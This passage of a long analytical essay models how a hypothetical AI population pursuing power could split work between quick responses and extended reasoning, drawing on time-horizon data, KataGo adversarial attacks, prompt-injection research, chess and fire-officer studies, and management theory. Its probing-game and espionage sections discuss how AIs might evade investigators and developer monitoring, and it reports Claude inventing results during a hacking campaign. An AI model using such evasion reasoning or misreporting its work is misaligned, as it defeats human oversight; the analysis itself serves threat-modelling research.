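If the failure rate falls during a task, short tasks become less reliable and very long ones more reliable. With a κ of 0.6, an agent would complete a 270-hour task 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% at a constant failure rate. The figures for 99% reliability and above are extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

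Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't establish this. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within every task, but some tasks have a higher rate than others. The long tasks it completes will mostly be those with a low rate, so the average rate will appear to fall with length.

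To separate the two explanations, Zhao compared repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results ruled out an average failure rate that stays constant or falls as a task goes on, though this relies on assumptions that the data can't test. The rate may rise, which would fit self-conditioning and make long plans less reliable. Alternatively, human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. In METR's newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

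In repeated runs, failures also cluster by task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an analysis in which the horizon became 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when an agent had to succeed on all four runs. It would become four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant. An AI population could exploit this clustering by rehearsing its routine jobs and building the plan from those it always completes, but more attempts wouldn't help with the jobs it always fails.

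Several problems make 27 hours an uncertain guide to a plan for gaining power:

- *The human times are imprecise.* ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Here, that would mean anything from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time was much more stable.
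- *Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length.* Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two, so a horizon in that range says little about how an agent would do on longer work.
- *Real work is messier.* Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with data on real work at AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's.
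- *Models are weaker at judgement.* Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

The agents in METR's tests can also reason as they work, so their horizons probably overstate what quick responses alone could do.

A plan that takes a person thousands of hours isn't necessarily one long task in METR's sense, because METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Suppose a population has 100 separate one-hour jobs, such as renting servers from 100 companies. With a half-life of 27 hours, each job has a 97.5% chance of success, and the chance that all 100 succeed is only 8%. But if the plan needs only 60 of the 100 servers, the population will almost certainly get them. Spare capacity protects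 the plan if some jobs fail, but not if one job exposes the others.

### Usual and dependable performance

Models can also be unreliable on tasks that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and related versions, the average fell to 86%.

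The top models answered every family correctly at least some of the time, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than inability. Other models were far less consistent. Among 12 that Kelly and colleagues compared in detail, the lowest consistency score was 18.6%, even though each of the 12 solved at least 98.5% of the families in at least one attempt. A test that counted only the best of several tries could easily mislead a population choosing a cheap model for routine work.

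These percentages don't estimate p for ordinary steps, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam around known weaknesses, using only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Results also varied widely between kinds of task, which the 86% doesn't show. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved it much less than work with text and symbols. If a routine step required a copy to read a photograph or a crowded screen, longer reasoning might do little to make the step dependable, but getting the same information as text might make it so.

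## Whether capable opponents turn routine steps into hard ones

People who oppose a plan can raise its critical fraction, q, which the earlier calculations treat as fixed. If they look for situations where quick responses fail, and create more of them, some routine steps become critical decisions. An AI population's record in ordinary business would then be a poor guide to how well its quick responses would work against investigators.

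### Average and worst cases

A method's average performance on typical inputs (its average case) can be far better than its performance on the input that suits it least (its worst case). Quicksort, a standard way to sort a list, picks one item as a pivot, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and repeats this on each part. It makes about 25 million comparisons on a typical list of a million items.

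*A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) describes a program that answers quicksort's comparisons while leaving the items' values undecided for as long as possible, then sets them so that each pivot is lower than almost everything left. Against one common version of quicksort, each round removed only two items, and sorting n items took about n²/4 comparisons. For a million items that is 250 billion, or 10,000 times the usual number. Choosing pivots at random doesn't help, because the program sets the values after each pivot is chosen. But the attack suits only quicksort. Insertion sort made the fewest possible comparisons against it, so an opponent needs to know something about how its target works.

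### A probing game

Suppose an AI population has a plan of 100 steps, and an investigator can probe one of them, for instance by asking an awkward question. A quick response is good enough at any step the investigator doesn't probe. At the probed step, a quick response exposes the plan half the time, and extended reasoning always avoids exposure. The AIs decide beforehand how many steps to use extended reasoning on. Their risk of exposure depends on what each side knows.

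| Steps with extended reasoning | AIs know where the probe will come | Neither side knows the other's choice | Investigator knows which steps got quick responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 99 | 0% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The probe raises q from zero to 1%, because it makes one of the 100 steps critical. If the AIs know which step it is, they need extended reasoning only there. If they don't, each extra step they reason hard about lowers the risk of exposure by half a percentage point. At $100 a step, they should reason hard about all 100 steps if exposure would cost them more than $20,000. A single hidden probe then costs them as much as a q of 100% would. In a plan of 10,000 steps, the threshold is $2 million.

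The investigator does even better by learning which steps the AIs handled without extended reasoning, perhaps from how fast the replies arrive. The AIs then gain nothing from extended reasoning unless they use it at every step.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

In the probing game, extended reasoning is assumed to defeat every probe. Experiments with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, show that it may not. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo can play from its neural network alone or add a tree search, whose size is measured in visits (roughly, the number of positions examined). Without search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

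*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs, called adversaries, that were trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked this trick, they trained another adversary with 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training used. This one lured KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

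| KataGo's search per move | Games the second adversary won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two results come from only 50 games each. KataGo lost most games even with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is a weak player that loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 against a leading online version of KataGo. People could therefore defeat an AI that was better than them at almost everything if they found a similar weakness.

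KataGo's estimated chance of winning also gave no useful warning. It stayed above 99% for most of a typical lost game, often until one move before the capture. A planner that used extended reasoning only when its confidence was low would have played these moves quickly.

### What search and training repaired

Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each game where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, about 300 times as many, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. Those eight positions were critical decisions, since more reasoning changed the choice and the result.

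But an early version of the adversary had won those games, after training against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits and learned to set its traps further ahead. The researchers chose five positions from games it had won against KataGo with 1 million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits in each, but KataGo still chose a losing move every time. An opponent that adapts to extended reasoning can thus create decisions that no practical amount of reasoning will get right.

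Retraining protected KataGo well against the original attack but less well against an updated one. In December 2022, its developer began training it on ring positions, and a later version won all 50 games against the original adversary with 32 visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a new adversary against each defended program. The results below are for 65,536 visits per move.

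| Defence | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

More search helped against some of the new attacks. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but in only 4% when it used 4,096.

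Tseng and colleagues conclude that it takes little compute to defend against a fixed attack but a lot to defend against an opponent that keeps adapting. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. An AI population might therefore be able to repair known weaknesses with fairly little compute, provided it could retrain its model.

The adversaries could also practise without limit against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses, which investigators might not be able to do. Go players had used KataGo since 2019 but, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. A supplier who met one copy of an AI population's model in the course of business could not practise this way, but the company that trained the model could, and any weakness the company found in the weights would affect every copy.

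### Attacks on language models

Extra reasoning protects language models well against some attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, planted misleading text in arithmetic problems and in web pages that an agent had to read. As OpenAI's o1 models reasoned for longer, the attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases almost never. Reasoning helped less when the rules were ambiguous, as with requests for harmful information, which attackers could often word so that answering didn't clearly break the rules. An AI answering a suspicious official would face this kind of ambiguity, because it would have no rule for predicting which reply would arouse suspicion.

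The benefit also depends on who can see the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models easier to attack when an opponent could read the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra compute helps most when a model is already robust. Copies working through a developer's service would be at a disadvantage because the developer could read their reasoning.

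Opponents can also attack the mechanism that decides when to reason. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) manipulated the text given to cascades, which try a cheap model before an expensive one. They could trigger the expensive model needlessly, raising token costs by up to 149%, or keep questions with the cheap model. Their attacks reduced accuracy by up to 85%. In *RerouteGuard* (2026), attacks on two of four routers forced the use of the expensive model close to 90% of the time. A 149% increase is small compared with the 99-fold saving in the earlier example, but the increase could be larger where the expensive model costs thousands of times more than the cheap one.

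An opponent can make a model reason longer on a step without making that step critical. *OverThink* (2025) describes attacks that plant text in material a model reads, so that the model reasons for much longer but gives the same answer. Such attacks make a plan's routine steps use more computation without changing its q.

### Making the other side think

Opponents can make decisions harder without exploiting a blind spot. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 chess opening positions that Stockfish rates as almost exactly equal. After adjusting for the players' ratings, human results still favoured one side, typically by about two percentage points. Each position tended to favour the same side in separate groups of players and in games played eight months later.

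Where the lean was large and consistent, the disfavoured side took about 4.2 seconds per move and the favoured side 2.5. The disfavoured side also took long thinks 2.3 times as often. A player could exploit this by steering towards positions that are equal with perfect play but demand more thought from the opponent. Park's data can't show that the positions cause the difference, because people who choose an opening may know it unusually well. The typical advantage is also small, so steering would probably add to an opponent's thinking time more than it changed results.

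Long thinking also gives the opponent time to prepare. In chess, both players can think during a turn, but only the player to move loses clock time. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) gives an example in which an attack and the defence against it each need four units of analysis. The attacker completes two units per period, so the attack is ready after two periods. The defender completes one unit per period while waiting and one more on its own turn, so it has three units if the attacker moves after two periods and all four if the attacker waits for a third. The attack therefore works only if it comes after exactly two periods.

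If the defender prepared twice as fast while waiting, the defence would be ready after two periods and the attack would never work. If the defender didn't know what to prepare for and did nothing while waiting, the defence would never be ready. So for an AI population, three days of extended reasoning might use up only compute while the plan was secret, but if investigators were alert, it would also give them three days to act.

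### Why many steps may go unopposed

Investigators have to ration their attention too. Suppose a probe costs them $1,000 in staff time, exposes a plan half the time when the AIs give a quick response, and exposing a plan is worth $1 million to them. If one business in 1,000 is a front for AIs, the average probe is worth at most $500. Investigators would then lose money by probing, so the AIs can use quick responses throughout.

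If one business in 100 is a front, a probe is worth up to $5,000 to investigators. The AIs then have to reason hard at 80% of their steps to bring the probe's value down to its $1,000 cost. The next table shows how this share changes if investigators use AI to probe for $10. Its figures assume that each step is a separate opportunity to probe, and that exposure would be far worse for the AIs than having to reason at length.

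| Businesses that are fronts | AIs' share of steps with extended reasoning, $1,000 probes | Same share, $10 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 99.8% |

In this game, the share of steps that need reasoning depends on how suspicious the investigators are and how many resources they need for a probe, not on how many resources the AIs need for reasoning. If reasoning took fewer resources, the AIs would use less overall, but the same number of steps would need it.

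Most institutions are probably closer to the zeros in the table. Much of Karnofsky's scenario involves people who want the deal to go through, such as a landlord who wants a tenant or a supplier who wants to be paid. They have little reason to look for faults while the plan is secret, whereas the professionals who played the poker program Libratus had the advantage of knowing from the start that they faced an opponent. But if one copy is exposed, investigators could probe all the others, and steps that had been routine for months might become critical within a day.

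A planner can also choose when and where to act. If it tries 30 targets and has a 10% chance of success with each, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders have to protect all 30. However, if each attempt also has a 5% chance of alerting someone who can stop the whole operation, 30 attempts have a 79% chance of raising the alarm.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people made a few decisions, such as whether to move from scouting to a break-in and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the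 human operator for two to ten minutes.

This division of labour resembles the selective reasoning that an AI population might use, with people doing the more demanding reasoning. It also shows that quick work can create more work for whoever checks it. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including login details that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims carefully, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

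Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the others failed because of good defences and how many because of Claude's mistakes, so we can't tell from this campaign how much the defenders raised q. A handful may have been enough for the group, since it could choose its targets and didn't need to break into any particular one.

The campaign was stopped by Anthropic, the company running the model, rather than by one of the targets. Each task could look legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. AIs working through a developer's service would face the same kind of opponent, one that can examine every step with little effort, but AIs running on their own servers would not.

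Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working has since spread to state agencies, criminals and lone individuals, though people still set the targets and review what the AI has stolen. Some criminals scan widely for poorly protected systems instead of attacking well-guarded ones, which keeps more of their steps routine. Anthropic selected these cases as the most notable it had found, so they probably overstate how well such operations usually go.

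### What strong opposition would need

Opponents would have to be alert to the danger. In the table of probes, investigators with $1,000 probes have no effect until they suspect more than one business in 500. Opponents would also have to know what to look for. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Every observation fitted a category, but the catalogue had no entries for the AI-directed behaviour that sets the speed and scale of the most dangerous operations.

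With comparable AI help, investigators could afford to probe widely, as the $10 column shows, but they might have to rely on copies of the model they suspect. A weaker model that they trusted could still be useful. KataGo's adversary found a fatal weakness in a far better player, though only because it had a copy of that player to practise against.

Opponents also have to act before the steps they want to affect are over. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals went from first access to large-scale theft within hours, so a ten-day investigation would have come too late to affect their decisions. Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to rebuild its tools whenever security products detected them. Against such a group, as in the Go experiments, a fixed defence soon stops working. A plan that takes months to earn money, recruit allies and secure a site leaves much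 more time for investigation, so even slow opponents could raise its q if they became suspicious early enough.

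## Fast judgement in human experts and what it suggests about AI

Fire officers, nurses and chess masters often make important decisions correctly within seconds, so an important decision can still be a routine step. Research on human experts suggests when quick judgement is reliable, and therefore which parts of an AI population's plan might not need extended reasoning.

### How fire officers decide

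In 1985, the psychologist Gary Klein began studying how fire officers choose what to do at the scene of a fire. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions." From interviews with officers, Klein and his colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps:

1. The officer notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and matches them to a pattern familiar from many earlier fires.
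2. The pattern brings one usual action to mind, along with expectations about what should happen next.
3. The officer tests the action by imagining how it would go.
4. If it seems to work, the officer carries it out. If it has a fault, the officer adjusts it, or drops it and considers the next most usual action.

When the match is very good, officers often skip the third step and act at once. The central claim of the model in Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* is that experience can make the first option a person considers a plausible one.

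One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a road sign. He first thought of a standard harness, but it fastens at the front, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a standard strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind, and sent for one. He decided in less than a minute and never compared two options. The belt was too big and the woman slipped through it, though a crew below caught her. The officer realised afterwards that a rope around her wrists would have been better. Someone who considers options one at a time and takes the first that looks workable may miss a better one.

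For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently, and asked what he had considered and why. Three of the incidents were stages of a single week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was unlike anything the local firefighters had faced.

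| How the officers decided | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 |

Officers relied on recognition for 81% of all the decisions and made 78% of them in under a minute. At the pumping station, recognition accounted for only 45% of decisions.

These figures don't show how often recognition led to the right choice, because Klein and colleagues studied how officers made decisions, not whether those decisions were good. The officers also described their thoughts from memory, in 11 cases more than three years later. They often recalled only one option, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest what the alternatives had been.

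Experts can also recognize quickly that something is wrong. In one house fire, an officer saw that his crew's water was having little effect and that the room was unusually hot and quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. An AI that noticed when a situation didn't match its expectations could use little compute to find some of the decisions that deserve extended reasoning.

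### First ideas in chess

In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that world-class chess players turned to good moves much sooner than weaker experts did, though they didn't consider many more moves. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet recalls de Groot's remark that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes.

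Later experiments suggest that only very strong chess players can rely on their first idea. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), Medvegy and colleagues asked 34 players, including grandmasters, for a quick move and then for alternatives. The first move was usually the best, and quality fell with each later suggestion. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the test with 92 players whose ratings averaged below 2000. These players' first moves were not reliably better than their later ones, and they kept the first move as their final choice only 37% of the time. Both experiments used the same four positions, so the skill level at which first moves become reliable is uncertain.

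Quick evaluations also improve with skill. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 63 strong players a series of positions for five seconds each and asked which side was better. Differences in rating explained 44% of the variation in the players' errors. If AI models are similar, a population of AIs that gave its routine work to small models couldn't assume that those models' first ideas would be as good as a stronger model's.

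### Dual-process theory and its critics

Dual-process theories divide thinking into fast, automatic thinking, often called System 1, and slow, effortful thinking, called System 2. A simple puzzle shows how the two can conflict. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. A little arithmetic would expose the mistake, yet about half the students at leading American universities gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones.

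In the recognition-primed model, an action comes to mind automatically and the officer then tests it deliberately, so both systems are involved. Critics object to separating the two systems so sharply. *Unconscious Intelligence in the Skilled Control of Expert Action* (2023) argues that experts can act automatically and intelligently at the same time. Gobet points out that chess players keep recognising patterns while they search, because each position they imagine suggests further moves. In his computer model of a grandmaster, 85% of the moves considered during search came from stored patterns, and the rest came from general rules of thumb.

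A language model's extended reasoning is also hard to separate from its quick responses, because the same network produces both. Better quick judgement should therefore make long reasoning more efficient. But if the network has a consistent blind spot, long reasoning may have it too.

### The dispute over blitz chess

In blitz chess, each player has about five minutes for the whole game, which leaves little time to search. If recognition accounts for most of chess skill, the best players at normal speed should also be the best at blitz. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Burns tested this on three sets of blitz tournaments. Blitz results explained up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, although players had less than 5% of the normal time.

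This shows that players keep roughly the same ranking in blitz, not that they play nearly as well. If lack of time made every player 500 rating points weaker, the ranking would stay the same. Heavy practice may also improve both recognition and search, in which case blitz results would predict ratings even if search mattered a lot.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games that the same top grandmasters played at about three minutes per move and at less than 30 seconds per move. They counted a move as a blunder when it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than a computer's choice. Blunders rose from 5.02 per 1,000 moves in the slower games to 6.85 in the faster ones, which Chabris and Hearst considered a substantial increase and evidence that searching ahead matters.

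Gobet draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5% more blunders, and he argues the increase should have been larger if search were the main source of their skill. He also notes that top players lose more games through small errors than through blunders, so counting blunders may miss much of the damage from faster play. For a long plan, the increase is modest but not trivial. If blunders were independent, a player would have an even chance of making 138 moves without one at the slower speed, and 101 at the faster speed.

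Gobet and Simon examined matches in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, which left him less time for each move (*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, 1996). He performed only about 100 rating points below his usual level, which they took as evidence that his skill depended more on recognizing patterns than on searching ahead. But a player who lost 100 points would be expected to score only 36% against a former equal.

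Deliberation helps even expert chess players when positions are complex. Moxley and colleagues (2012) let players think for five minutes, and players at every level tended to improve on the first move they mentioned. The quality of that first move explained 7.8% of the variation in ratings, while the quality of the final choice explained 15.2%. Chassy and colleagues object that players in such experiments typically study a position for a couple of minutes before proposing a move, so the first move was hardly quick.

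In a 2026 analysis of professional games, the economist Uwe Sunde and his colleagues found that faster moves were better on average, even when positions were of similar measured difficulty, according to Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions*. Sunde suggests that players think longest when they fail to grasp a position quickly. So, as with Howard's data, the pattern doesn't support the headline's claim that longer thought made the moves worse.

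### Two conditions for reliable intuition

Klein spent much of his career studying successful intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied its errors. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgement. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen. The expert must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

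Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some recognised dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, using signs, some of which were not in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. In a study lasting many years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted distant political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

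Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because a wrong intuition can feel as convincing as a sound one. Experts can also be skilled at one part of their job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of financial analysts, who may be good at judging a company's prospects but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

### Ordinary work and an unprecedented struggle

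Ordinary coding meets both conditions well, since a test can show within seconds whether a program works. Writing and persuasion meet them less fully, because a reader's reply or a customer's signature gives some feedback but often doesn't show what worked. Still, these tasks are common enough for developers to train models on huge numbers of examples. Much of the business work in Karnofsky's scenario, such as renting servers and writing to suppliers, is of this kind.

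A struggle for power against humanity would not meet the second condition, because nobody has practised one. An AI population that failed might not get another attempt, so the clearest feedback could come too late to use. Some of the judgements also resemble ones that human professionals make badly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found poor performance among court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts, who all judge what people have done or will do. Predicting whether an ally will become an informer is a similar task.

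It is less clear whether such a struggle would also fail the first condition. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as an activity where good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. If such a struggle is similar, extended reasoning could help where practice was missing. But some outcomes, such as how a country's politics will change over ten years, may be impossible to predict, however long an AI reasons.

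The AIs might be able to rehearse in simulation. Kahneman and Klein credit fire officers' skill partly to "virtual experience", since officers spend years imagining fires and talking about them. Copies of the AI could play landlords, officials and investigators in millions of practice runs, much as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself. But AlphaGo Zero practised with the exact rules of Go, while the simulated investigators would be based on the model's predictions, which could be wrong.

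Practice with misleading feedback can make judgement worse. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true. AIs that rehearsed against copies with their own mistaken assumptions could become confident in the same way.

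The AIs could instead practise the component skills on real tasks. An unprecedented plan might consist largely of familiar work. The pumping-station fire gives some support for this, because officers still made 10 of its 22 decisions by recognition. But they had to bring in consultants, so their experience of ordinary fires wasn't enough.

Even a large increase in deliberation might leave q, the critical fraction, fairly low. Suppose a plan of 10,000 steps has 200 real decision points. If the AIs deliberated as often as the officers did, they would do so at about 25 of these points in familiar conditions and 109 in conditions like the pumping station's. If every deliberated decision were critical, q would rise from 0.25% to 1.1%. This is only an illustration, since it rests on one fire. People can also deliberate without changing their choice, or miss decisions that needed more thought.

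### Where the comparison with people fails

A model's quick responses draw on far more examples than any person could see. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.2 billion words in 50 years, while developers train leading models on trillions of tokens. Quick responses may therefore cover many situations that would be new to a human expert. However, reading about a negotiation isn't the same as conducting one and seeing the result, so volume alone doesn't satisfy the second condition.

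Models can also fail where people find the answer obvious, as the inconsistent results on *Humanity's First Exam* showed. Success on hard cases is a less reliable sign of success on easy ones for a model than for a person. Human experts have blind spots too. Strong chess players who see a familiar solution often miss a better, less familiar one.

A model may also lack the kind of warning that saved the fire crew, whose officer could tell that something was wrong in the burning house. The Go program KataGo often estimated a high chance of winning until just before it lost its ring of stones.

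Finally, computers can gain much more from search than people can. Gobet notes that computers, unlike people, can make up for missing knowledge by examining huge numbers of positions. Kasparov lost about 100 rating points when he had less time to think, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network was 2,130 points weaker without search. The comparison is rough, because Kasparov could still look ahead and the network couldn't. But it suggests that the small losses of human experts under time pressure may greatly understate how much an AI would lose by answering quickly against an opponent that reasoned at length.

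## Strategic and operational decisions in firms and armies

An individual expert has to switch between quick judgement and careful thought, but an organisation can assign them to different people. Most employees follow procedures, while a few senior people work on unusual problems. Firms and armies have long divided work this way, and their experience gives some idea of how far an AI population could rely on a few carefully considered decisions and a lot of routine work.

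### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), the economist Herbert Simon called a decision "programmed" if it comes up often enough for an organisation to have a set procedure for it. Reordering office supplies is an example. He called a decision "non-programmed" if it is new, poorly structured and consequential. Simon saw these as two ends of a range.

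His example of a non-programmed decision was General Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings in 1944. The example included all the work of gathering information and devising plans, as well as the final order. This makes the critical fraction, q, hard to count, because the order was one step but the preparation took a great many, some of which also needed careful thought. An AI population facing a decision like this might need far more than one long run of reasoning.

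Management by exception, which the engineer Frederick Taylor recommended in 1903, applies the same distinction to a manager's time. Subordinates handle everything that goes as expected, and the manager sees only short reports of unusually good or bad results.

Some programmed decisions still need thought, though. A clerk who pays an invoice in the usual way may be paying a fraudster, and a few minutes' thought might prevent it. Other decisions are new but deserve little thought, such as how to furnish an office.

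### Garicano's model of a hierarchy

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano published a model of why firms pass problems up a hierarchy. In the model, workers face both common and rare problems during production, and learning to solve each kind takes effort. A worker who can't solve a problem asks someone else, who must spend time on it even if they don't know the answer either. Workers can't easily tell who knows the answer. If they could, they would take each problem straight to the right specialist.

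Under these conditions, the most productive arrangement is a pyramid. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a smaller group of experts. These experts learn to solve less common problems and pass what remains to a still smaller group.

How much workers should learn depends on how much expert time their learning saves. Suppose an expert costs $300 an hour and takes half an hour to solve a certain kind of problem. If a worker faces that problem five times a year, teaching the worker to solve it saves $750 a year. Training that costs $1,000 a year isn't worthwhile in that case, but it would be if the problem came up ten times a year. Better communication reduces the expert time each question takes, so workers learn less and ask more. Cheaper training has the opposite effect.

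One expert can support 1/(u·h) workers, where u is the share of problems that workers pass to the expert and h is the time the expert spends on each of those problems divided by the time a worker spends per problem. The table assumes that each worker gets one problem an hour.

| Share of problems passed up | Workers per expert, 15 minutes each | Workers per expert, 2 hours each | Workers per expert, 40 hours each |
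|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 500 | 25 |
| 1% | 400 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 40 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 8 | 1 | 0.05 |

If workers each face one problem an hour and pass 1% of them to an expert who needs two hours to solve each, the expert can support 50 workers. If the share rises to 10%, those 50 workers pass up five problems an hour, which take the expert ten hours to solve. By the end of an eight-hour day, the expert has solved four of 40 problems and has nine days of work waiting.

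Delays build up well before that point. In a standard queueing model, where problems arrive at random and vary in length, problems that take two hours on average wait an average of two hours for an expert who is busy half the time. If the expert is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 18 hours. A firm that couldn't accept an average wait of more than two hours would give each expert 25 workers instead of 50. Waits would be longer still if problem lengths were heavy-tailed.

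A middle layer of supervisors can save the time of a firm's scarcest experts. Suppose 10,000 workers refer 1,000 problems an hour to their superiors, of which 900 take 15 minutes to solve and 100 take two hours. If every problem goes straight to top experts, the firm needs 425 of them. If supervisors first spend 15 minutes on each problem and solve the 900 easy ones, the firm needs 250 supervisors but only 200 top experts.

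In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted a later version of the model to data on US lawyers and estimated that hierarchy raises the lawyers' output by at least 30%. That gain is valuable to a law firm but far smaller than the 99-fold saving in the earlier example, partly because the difference in cost between junior and senior lawyers is much smaller than the one between quick responses and extended reasoning in that example.

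AI copies would have two advantages over Garicano's workers. Training a model once gives every copy the same knowledge, so it could be worth teaching them to solve much rarer problems. A copy could also handle harder problems by switching to a higher effort setting, without having to explain them to an expert.

If exceptions became common, an AI population could move chips from routine work to extended reasoning, which a firm can't do with its clerks. The population would then slow down instead of building a queue. With the earlier example's figures, raising q from 1% to 10% would cut the number of steps it could run on the same budget by about 90%.

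### How much top managers matter

If a few decisions at the top shape a firm's results, changing the person who makes them should have a visible effect. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 senior managers who moved between large US firms. They tested how much the managers' identities helped explain each firm's policies after accounting for the firm's lasting characteristics, its current circumstances and the year.

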